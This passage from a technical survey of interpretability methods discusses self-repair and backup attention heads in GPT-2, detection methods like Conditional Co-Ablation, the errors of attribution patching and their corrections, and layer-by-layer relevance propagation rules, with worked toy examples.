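Removing all eleven components together has an effect 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Neither group looks important while the other is in place.

The eight backups, which Gong and colleagues credit for the small drop in the margin, provide only about half of the compensation by the paper's own figures. Removing the name movers raises the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Those 133 heads include the negative heads, so this fits well with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found.

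Conditional Co-Ablation (CoAx) is a method for finding backups. The analyst supplies a primary set S, here the name movers. For every other head u, CoAx measures how much ablating u changes the logits when S is present and again when S has been removed. The score is the increase:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u with S removed) − E(effect of ablating u with S present)

E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability on the intact run, averaged over prompts. A head scores about zero if it is irrelevant or if it matters equally with and without S. A backup head scores high because it matters much more once S is removed.

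Gong and colleagues prove two propositions about this approach. The first is that scores from the intact model can fail to tell a backup from a useless component. The proof constructs a model whose logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed, b is the activation of a backup component, and w is a fixed direction in the logits. A second component, with activation n, does not appear in the formula. Both b and n equal 1. When q = 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so ablating the backup has no effect and the derivative with respect to b is zero. The same is true of the second component and n. Any score based only on each component's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect must give the two components the same value. When q = 0, ablating the backup removes w from the output, but ablating the second component still has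 no effect.

This shows that such pairs can exist, but it doesn't show that real backups are like this. The backups in GPT-2 Small already contribute 0.57 to the margin on intact runs. The proposition also leaves out information about relationships between components. Without any ablation, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers. This ranking recovered the backups almost as well as CoAx did.

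The second proposition says what the extra ablation measures. The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus their two single effects. For the earlier example of a perfect backup unit, both single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is 1. The interaction among three components is whatever remains of their joint effect after subtracting all the single effects and pairwise interactions, and so on for larger sets. The effect of ablating u once S is gone is then

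effect of u alone + all pairwise interactions between u and a member of S + all three-way interactions between u and two members of S + …

The proof expands the joint effect of S and u into these terms and subtracts the same expansion for S. Every term without u cancels. With three name movers, seven interaction terms remain, and CoAx measures their sum without computing them individually.

The expansion is exact for any network, including an untrained one, so it is not evidence that a network contains backups. It also gives only the sum of the interactions, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. In the IOI circuit, the higher-order terms mattered little. A score that used only pairwise interactions did nearly as well as the full score, although it needed about twice as many runs of the model.

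The main test was whether CoAx could find the eight known backups among 141 heads. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model (a refined form of attribution patching) | 0.665 |
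| Ablation effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
| The same refined attribution patching, after removal minus before | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

The fourth row shows that most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, and that an approximate gradient score can benefit from this comparison as much as an exact ablation. Although CoAx scores 0.941, only four of its top eight heads are known backups. Some of the other four may be backups that nobody had labelled, but the test can't show that.

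To test whether any damage of this size would make the same heads compensate, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in lost margin, change to the output distribution and depth. Using the 16 closest matches as the primary set gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Normalization does not explain the result either, since freezing it raised the score to 0.983.

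A harder objection is that the test is partly circular, because researchers originally identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to build a second list of heads that attend to the correct name and copy it but make small direct contributions. CoAx scored 0.983 on these five heads, and single ablation scored 0.444. Three of the five were on the original list, so the two tests are not fully independent.

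They also tested whether the heads CoAx selects do any repairing. They ablated the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from before the ablation, so that these heads could not respond to it. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the known backups instead and 0.27 when they held random heads. Adding the same eight heads to the circuit reduced its error on a completeness test from 0.47 to 0.24.

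The evidence beyond this circuit is much weaker. Across twelve combinations of prompt template and primary set, the rank correlation between heads' CoAx scores and the amount of repair they did averaged only 0.123, although it was positive in eleven of them. On eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, the primary set was four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. In every model, removing ten more heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing ten random heads. But two gradient scores from the intact model did about as well on average. Removing the heads chosen by CoAx did 6.70 times as much damage as random removal, compared with 6.59 and 6.86 times for the gradient scores. Nobody has labelled the true backups in these models, so it is still unclear how often CoAx finds heads that ordinary scores would miss.

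CoAx also requires the analyst to supply the primary set. The set can be incomplete, since a single name mover was enough for a score of 0.94. Wrong members do more harm, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. Single ablation is a poor way to choose the set because self-repair masks the effect of removing the heads that belong in it. Direct logit attribution is more promising because it is computed on the intact run, before any repair. For their second list, Gong and colleagues took the name-copying heads with the largest direct contributions and recovered exactly the three known name movers, but this worked only because they already knew what kind of head to look for.

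### A learned function or a by-product?

Networks have no obvious reason to develop backups, since nobody ablates their components in normal use. One early suggestion was that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets activations to zero and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. McGrath and colleagues rule this out as a general explanation because their model had backups despite being trained without dropout, though dropout could still play a role in GPT-2. They conjecture that training updates sometimes break components by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they have not tested this.

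Most of the known mechanisms are easier to explain as by-products of components that serve other purposes, as normalization does. Copy suppression is useful on intact runs because it keeps the model from being too confident in words it has just seen, and it produces repair only because an ablation leaves less to suppress. For backup heads, Rushing and Nanda suggest an "iterative inference" hypothesis, in which each layer improves on a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can then do the same job, and the first to do it writes a signal that keeps the others from repeating it. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. The backup name movers do copy names in other kinds of text, which fits this account. But Rushing and Nanda note that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis can't hold for every task.

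In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it. When they doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like repair. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. This shows that the models learned to correct the previous layer, but not that they learned to survive its removal, and Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to removal may have a separate cause. The pattern also cannot explain the IOI backups, because GPT-2 does not show it.

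Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the strongest case that nothing new switches on after an ablation. They gave four models true and false versions of the same statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then moved these core neurons gradually from their normal value (a dose of λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution was close to a straight line:

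contribution = own + γ · λ

In 52 of these the slope γ was negative, so the component contributed more as the core contributed less. On this account, the slope is already present in the intact model, and an ablation moves the component along its line. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but swapping a neuron's value does not necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm the way deleting a head does.

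The main study covers a single task and only components whose output vocabulary is related to truth or falsehood. But seven of the ten IOI heads that the researchers could test also followed a line with a negative slope. Data that Gong and colleagues collected for a different purpose also suggest a linear relationship. As they scaled down the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, whereas a backup that switched on at a threshold would show a jump.

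The dose scale also helps show when an ablation takes a model outside its normal range. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false version. The midpoint, 4, does not indicate which statement is true. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −4, which pushes the model towards "false" much more strongly than the false statement itself does. Later components may then be reacting to that push rather than to a missing part. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is safer, but it can still give a large dose when the two statements produce similar activations. Ahmad and colleagues find that their straight lines no longer hold beyond λ = −1, so responses to such extreme values may be a poor guide to normal behaviour.

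Rushing and Nanda have the same worry, and recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing normalization. However, repair in the IOI circuit does not seem to be just an artefact of extreme values. CoAx found the backups about equally well whether Gong and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, averages, values from other prompts or random noise, with scores from 0.941 to 0.974. In the experiment that scaled down the name movers, the backups were already responding at the first step, when the name movers were still at three quarters of their normal output.

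## Attribution patching: estimating an intervention from one gradient

Measuring effects by patching or ablation takes one run of the model per component. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024), so patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from a single gradient. The gradient is the exact slope of the output at one point, and the estimate assumes that this slope stays the same as each activation changes from its original value to its patched value.

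### Two forward passes and one backward pass

The method comes from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*. Let a be a component's activation on the prompt that receives the patch, a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and δ = a′ − a. Let M be the measure of behaviour, such as a logit difference. The analyst runs the model once on each prompt, saves the activations, and computes the gradient of M with one backward pass on the first prompt. Then, for every component,

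estimated effect = ∇M · δ

where ∇M is the gradient with respect to that component's activation. After the backward pass only multiplication and addition remain, so extra components cost almost nothing. In GPT-2 XL, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching costs about as much as four, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster.

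The estimates are also additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each token position. As with direct logit attribution, this follows from the algebra and is not evidence that the scores are accurate.

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidate components, then checking them with activation patching. The check catches overestimated effects, but underestimates are more serious because they can keep a component off the candidate list, so it is never checked.

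*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the idea to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later component's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. EAP can't distinguish between edges if M is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. The divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so its gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

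### Where the error comes from

A Taylor expansion separates the estimate from its error:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The left side is the true effect of the patch. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, so δᵀHδ measures how the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Φ is the remainder. If the second derivatives change along the path at a rate of at most L₃, then |Φ| is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6.

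Halving the size of the patch halves the estimate, but it cuts the quadratic error to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. The method should therefore work best for small patches, as Nanda found on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for attention heads and most layer outputs, but bad for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream.

Normalization makes the residual stream especially difficult for attribution patching. Lengthening a vector does not change its normalized version, so the derivative in the vector's own direction is zero. If a patch replaces the final stream with its negative, every logit changes sign (ignoring biases). But the change lies along the stream's own direction, so attribution patching gives the patch a score of zero.

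### Early measurements and AtP*

Syed and colleagues compared their edge scores with those from activation patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. However, the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the two spreads were almost equal and that the estimates were mostly noisy rather than uniformly too large.

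A few edges scored far too high. When the researchers gradually moved the activations on these edges towards their corrupted values, the effect rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses components. The first is saturated attention. When only one key vector changes, the attention weight on that key is a sigmoid function of its attention score. Suppose a patch lowers the score from 6 to −2. The weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02.

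The fix recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for what comes after. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total. To catch such cases, GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the scores. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the component's score is 1.0. The average no longer estimates the total effect, but it makes the component less likely to be left off the shortlist.

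AtP* combines both fixes. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. The three neurons that GradDrop helped most had direct effects 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios fit the explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Averaging over many prompts also reduced GradDrop's benefit, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair.

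AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the components outside the shortlist and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. This gives an upper confidence bound on the largest effect the shortlist missed. The check relies on effects being roughly additive, so interactions between components can bias it.

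### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such fixes are incomplete because they correct the nonlinearity closest to the component, while most of the error comes from the response of the whole network after it. For one neuron with input z and output f(z), let g stand for everything that follows. The chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = g″ · f′(z)² + g′ · f″(z)

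The first term comes from curvature in the rest of the network, and the second from the neuron's own curvature. Across three model families, the full second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the correlation between them was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² left an error of more than 750%, which is larger than the error without the correction.

That is good evidence against using f″(z) alone, but weak evidence about where the curvature is. The local term in the formula is g′ · f″(z), and g′ differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Leaving out g′ would ruin the correction even if the rest of the network were linear.

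Other results in the paper suggest that the curvature of the neuron's own activation function matters a lot. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% for patches to neurons' inputs and 4.3% for patches to their outputs. Kramár and colleagues note that the true effect is the same whether the patch is applied to the input or the output. The choice only determines whether the estimate treats the activation function as a straight line. Most of the error for MLP neurons therefore seems to come from that approximation, which an analyst can avoid by patching the output.

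The argument is stronger for the output of an attention head, which has no activation function, so all the curvature lies downstream. In a comparison on Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and a correction based on the full second derivative reduced it to 1.0%.

This correction adds the quadratic term from the Taylor expansion to the estimate. Building H would take a lot of computation, but the calculation only needs the product Hδ. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result again. Zhang and Wang call the method HVP, for Hessian-vector product.

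The same term also serves as a warning. Their reliability score is

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable. When R is near 1, the missing term is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. The paper proves that if α is below 1, the true relative error is between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where α is the bound on the remainder divided by the size of the quadratic term. But α depends on L₃, which is unknown in practice. With L₃ estimated from three points along each patch, the resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

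The score is therefore a useful but imperfect screen for inaccurate estimates. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

### How much the correction helps

A single quadratic correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, computes a new gradient and quadratic term at the start of each, and adds the results. For smooth functions, this divides the bound on the remainder by K².

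Zhang and Wang compared these methods on the five heads with the largest true effects. The table shows the average absolute error on those heads as a share of the range of true effects. For the last column, they moved one head at a time along its patch and averaged the gradient at ten points, which is integrated gradients applied to a single head.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients |
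|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

The multi-step correction works very well on IOI in two of the three models. In the third, Pythia-410M, one step more than doubles the error, and five steps bring it only slightly below the uncorrected level. On factual prompts, the corrections barely help. The paper's text reports that the one-step correction cuts the error for attention heads by 72–90%, but those figures are medians over all heads, including the many that hardly matter.

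The factual results are hard to explain by curvature. Because integrated gradients is complete, its score along a head's own patch should approach the true effect as the number of points grows. But here two different ways of following the path give nearly the same large error. Going from 10 points to 35 did not help on IOI in Pythia-410M either, where the error was 18.47%. Perhaps the output changes so abruptly that even 35 points miss the change. The gradients and the measured effects may also describe slightly different interventions, for example because they cover different token positions. In that case, no higher-order correction would close the gap.

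Where the correction works, it can change which heads an analyst studies. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small detects repeated names in the IOI task. Its true effect of 0.765 ranks 7th among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, low enough to drop out of most circuits. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, although the actual error was 3.4 times the estimate. One step of HVP correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all heads, however, the correction hardly changed the rank correlation with the true effects (0.568 before and 0.567 after).

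Cost is a more basic problem. HVP for one head takes two backward passes, while a single forward pass with the patch in place would measure that head's effect exactly. Integrated gradients for one head is even harder to justify except as a benchmark, because it uses ten gradients to approximate the result of one run. Zhang and Wang describe a cheaper procedure that computes one product for all components together and reads off each component's part. For component i, that part is

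½ δᵢᵀ (Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + … + Hᵢₙδₙ)

where Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives with respect to components i and j. Only the term with Hᵢᵢ belongs to the effect of patching i alone. The others describe how i interacts with everything else, so the cheap version estimates a different quantity.

### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) later measured these drawbacks by testing several methods on the 14,336 neurons of one MLP layer in Gemma-2-9B. The table gives results for IOI prompts. Error here is the summed absolute error over all neurons divided by the summed absolute effects, so the percentages are not comparable with those above.

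| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| The same, with exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| AtP*, with exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| One-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

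Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with five-step HVP (Hessian-vector product) took longer than measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly. This is partly due to the implementation, which can run many patches in one batch. In another test, on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact measurements.

Guided-AP, the method the paper proposes, corrects estimates without calculating curvature. It relies on the observation that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. It first measures 64 neurons exactly, choosing them evenly from eight groups sorted by the size of their estimates. It uses this sample's median error to correct the estimates for all neurons it does not measure. It then makes another 192 measurements, on the neurons with the largest estimates.

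Suppose the estimates for five sampled neurons are too low by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. The median error is 0.02, so Guided-AP adds 0.02 to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. Using the mean would add 0.096, mostly because of the neuron with the 0.40 error.

Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17–26% on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B and by 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time only on checking the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The benefit is mostly a lower total error. An analyst who only wants a shortlist gains little, because both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in Gemma.

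A second version of Guided-AP measures heads on 50 calibration prompts, computes each head's average error, and uses that error to correct the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% and 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the method measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were large, so the errors it learned from were not typical. Where the correction helped, the researchers projected that it would save computation overall only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

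### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

Many researchers use attribution scores to find a circuit. They usually test the circuit for faithfulness, meaning that it still reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that more accurate scores do not always lead to more faithful circuits.

They proposed EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, with u and u′ also denoting the first component's output on the two prompts, the score is

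score = (u′ − u) · (average gradient with respect to v's input over m blends)

They used m = 5. Averaging avoids zero gradients from saturation. It also makes KL divergence usable, because the divergence has a nonzero slope away from the original prompt. But the score differs from the single-head integral in the earlier table because all the activations change together from blend to blend. Even with infinitely many blends, it need not equal the effect of patching that one edge.

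Across six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The difference was greatest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. Without that edge, most of the circuit has no input. When the researchers removed the disconnected parts of the EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges, nothing was left.

However, EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the true effects of patching. They had a higher linear correlation with the true effects, but EAP's scores better matched the true ranking of all edges. EAP-IG did better among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit. On a task where the model names the category of an object, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while circuits built from exact patching scores did not reach full faithfulness.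 Hanna and colleagues suspect it may have done so by leaving out components that lower the model's performance. Exact scores were clearly better on IOI, where they quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while both gradient methods with the usual logit difference levelled off at 0.6.

The two goals differ because a score describes the effect of changing one component while the rest stay intact, whereas a faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. When two heads back each other up, exact scores of zero would leave both out of the circuit. An inaccurate method that gives both a high score would produce a better circuit.

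GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, may be an example. It changes the backward pass through the attention softmax to counter a form of self-repair. Suppose two tokens carry the same information and a head gives each half of its attention. Lowering the attention score of one moves weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, which matches the true effect of a small change to either score alone. GIM removes the compensating term, so both tokens can get credit.

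This should make the scores less accurate for single patches, and it did in most of Zhang and Wang's tests. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, GIM's error on the top five heads was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. GIM was significantly worse on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. But when they compared the methods over all heads in Pythia-410M on 20 prompts, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, so the result depends on which heads are included.

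Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-by-layer propagation rules. Zhang and Wang say it improves the faithfulness of circuits, but they leave it out of their accuracy comparison because it scores different units. We therefore cannot tell from its faithfulness results how well it estimates individual patches.

More accurate scores often lead to more faithful circuits. Zhang and Wang tested circuits on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, in six combinations of model and task. Five-step HVP beat both EAP and EAP-IG in five of them, on both of the benchmark's measures of faithfulness. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B. Five-step HVP had reduced the error on that model's top heads from 16.53% to 6.58%, but on one of the two measures, its circuits departed further from the full model than plain EAP's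 did (0.0544 versus 0.0445).

### The backup unit again

The toy model with a backup unit outputs y = a + 2·ReLU(0.5 − a), with a = 1. Setting a to zero leaves y unchanged, so the true effect is 0. The slope at a = 1 is 1 and δ is −1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of −1.

The second derivative at a = 1 is zero, so HVP leaves the estimate at −1. The reliability score is also zero, which marks the estimate as perfectly reliable. The theorem does not apply because it assumes the second derivatives change at a limited rate, and the slope jumps from 1 to −1 at a = 0.5. Most current language models use smooth activation functions, which satisfy the assumption. But a smooth bend can be almost as sharp as a kink, and then L₃ is so large that the bound is useless.

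Integrating the gradient along the path gives the correct total of 0, because the slopes on the two halves cancel. Five-step HVP estimates −0.2, which is closer than the single-step estimate. All of the improvement comes from computing new gradients, because the quadratic term is zero at every step. For an odd number of steps K, the estimate is −1/K, so the error shrinks as 1/K, more slowly than the 1/K² rate derived for smooth functions.

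Nanda noticed something similar in the backup heads of GPT-2 Small. Their responses cancel out over a complete patch, but the slope at the start can still be large, so attribution patching flags a redundant head as important. Nanda sees this as an advantage of the linear approximation. The toy model supports that view, because the estimates for a and b (−1 and 0) add up to the effect of setting both to zero, while the exact single-component effects are both 0.

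### Patching several components at once

That agreement is a coincidence of the toy model. When an experimenter patches several components together, the second-order expansion is

joint effect ≈ Σᵢ ∇ᵢM · δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The first sum is the attribution patching estimate, and HVP for individual components adds the second. The third sum contains the cross terms, one for every pair of components. No correction for single components includes these terms, so Guided-AP would omit them even if it measured every component exactly.

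Suppose the output is the product of two activations, y = a₁a₂, where both are 1 and the patch sets both to 0. Setting either one alone to 0 lowers the output by 1. The function is linear in each activation separately, so attribution patching gives the exact effect of −1 for each, and both reliability scores are zero. These estimates add up to −2, but patching both activations together lowers the output from 1 to 0, a joint effect of −1. The cross term accounts for the difference of +1.

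Zhang and Wang ignore the cross terms because they do not affect the ranking of individual components, but acknowledge that they affect tests of whole circuits. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that these terms can be large. For each attention head in Qwen3-8B on the IOI task, they compared the head's own curvature term with its cross terms with the other heads, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the median head, the combined cross terms were 5.8 times as large as the head's own term with 32 heads, and 77.2 times as large with all 1,152.

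## Propagation rules applied layer by layer

Attribution patching relies on the chain rule, which multiplies derivatives through the layers without error but describes only a vanishingly small change. Propagation methods also work backwards, but they divide a finite total, which is either the output or its change from a baseline. They split this total among the units of the layer below, then split each unit's share in the same way, and so on down to the input. Even if each split is exact by some sensible standard and the total stays the same throughout, the final scores may differ from those given by applying the same standard to the whole network.

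### The rules

Let Rⱼ be the credit that unit j has received, and let sᵢⱼ be the share of it that goes to unit i in the layer below. The methods in this section mostly follow the formula

Rᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ Rⱼ, with Σᵢ sᵢⱼ = 1 for every j

Each layer therefore conserves the total, and going back through several layers means multiplying the matrices of shares. The methods differ in how they choose the shares.

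| Method | Share of unit j's credit that goes to unit i | Total that stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), z-rule | xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ | The output |
| LRP, z⁺-rule | The same, counting only positive products | The output |
| DeepLIFT, linear layer | wᵢⱼΔxᵢ / Δhⱼ | The output's change from the baseline |
| DeepSHAP | φᵢ(hⱼ) / Δhⱼ | The output's change from the baseline |
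| Attention rollout | Attention that position j pays to position i | 1 for each position |

Here xᵢ is an activation, wᵢⱼ is a weight, Δ is a change from the baseline, and φᵢ(hⱼ) is the Shapley value of input i for the unit hⱼ.

Suppose a neuron adds up contributions of 3 and −1 and has a relevance of 2. The z-rule gives its inputs 3 and −1, while the z⁺-rule gives them 2 and 0. Both conserve the total. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, so a little relevance is lost at each step. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a purely linear network, the z-rule gives each input exactly the amount by which the output would fall without it. In a ReLU network without biases, the z-rule reduces to gradient times input, so it also misses changes in the output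 that the current slope doesn't capture.

DeepLIFT avoids that problem by using ratios of finite changes. For a nonlinearity with a single input, its Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input. In the earlier counterexample, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½. Multiplying by the change in x gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in f.

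DeepSHAP uses Shapley values. Here, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input switches from its baseline value to its actual one, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could switch. Finding these values for a whole network usually takes too much computation, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed computing them for small components, where this is easy, and combining the results with a chain rule.

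Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend this to chains of different models. In one of their examples, a bank's loan model takes a credit score and a fraud score from two other companies. Each company can divide the attribution its model receives among that model's inputs, so nobody has to share a proprietary model. They prove by induction that the attributions add up to the same total at every stage, and show that the final attributions are exact Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear.

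Even the linear case has an exception, which occurs when a hidden unit has the same value on the input and the baseline. The rule would then divide by zero, so Chen and colleagues set the result to zero. For example, let h = x₁ − x₂ and y = h, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The exact Shapley values are 1 and −1, but the rule gives both inputs a score of 0 because h is 0 on both the input and the baseline. Both pairs of scores add up to the correct total of 0.

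Attention rollout, the last method in the table, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Each position's attention weights add up to 1, so each row of the product does too. But an attention weight doesn't measure how much a token contributes, because a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero adds nothing to the head's output. The formula also leaves out the MLP layers.

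Experiments in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* suggest that multiplying the matrices can make token rankings worse. For each method, the researchers removed the highest-ranked tokens from prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and separately removed all the other tokens. They combined the results into one score, where higher is better. On factual prompts, rollout scored 2.46, a random ranking 8.56 and a plain average of attention weights 19.21. Rollout beat the random ranking on two other datasets but still scored below the plain average on both (28.85 against 72.40, and 7.14 against 11.53).

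### A two-layer example

Rollout leaves out parts of the network, but a method can go wrong even if it includes everything and splits the credit perfectly at each layer. Consider the network

h₁ = x₁x₂, h₂ = x₁, y = h₁h₂

with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, so that y rises from 0 to 1.

In the top layer, y is a product of two units that both go from 0 to 1. Neither has any effect without the other, so their Shapley values are ½ and ½. In the bottom layer, h₁ is also a product, so x₁ and x₂ each get half of its credit. All of h₂'s credit goes to x₁. The final scores are

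x₁: ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾

x₂: ½ · ½ = ¼

These add up to 1, as they should. But the network as a whole computes y = x₁²x₂, which stays at 0 until both inputs are 1. Whichever input changes to 1 last produces the entire change in output, so the exact Shapley values are ½ and ½.

The error comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as if either could switch on without the other. The Shapley calculation for the top layer includes the case where h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. No input produces that case, because h₁ can only be 1 if x₁ is 1, and then h₂ is 1 too.

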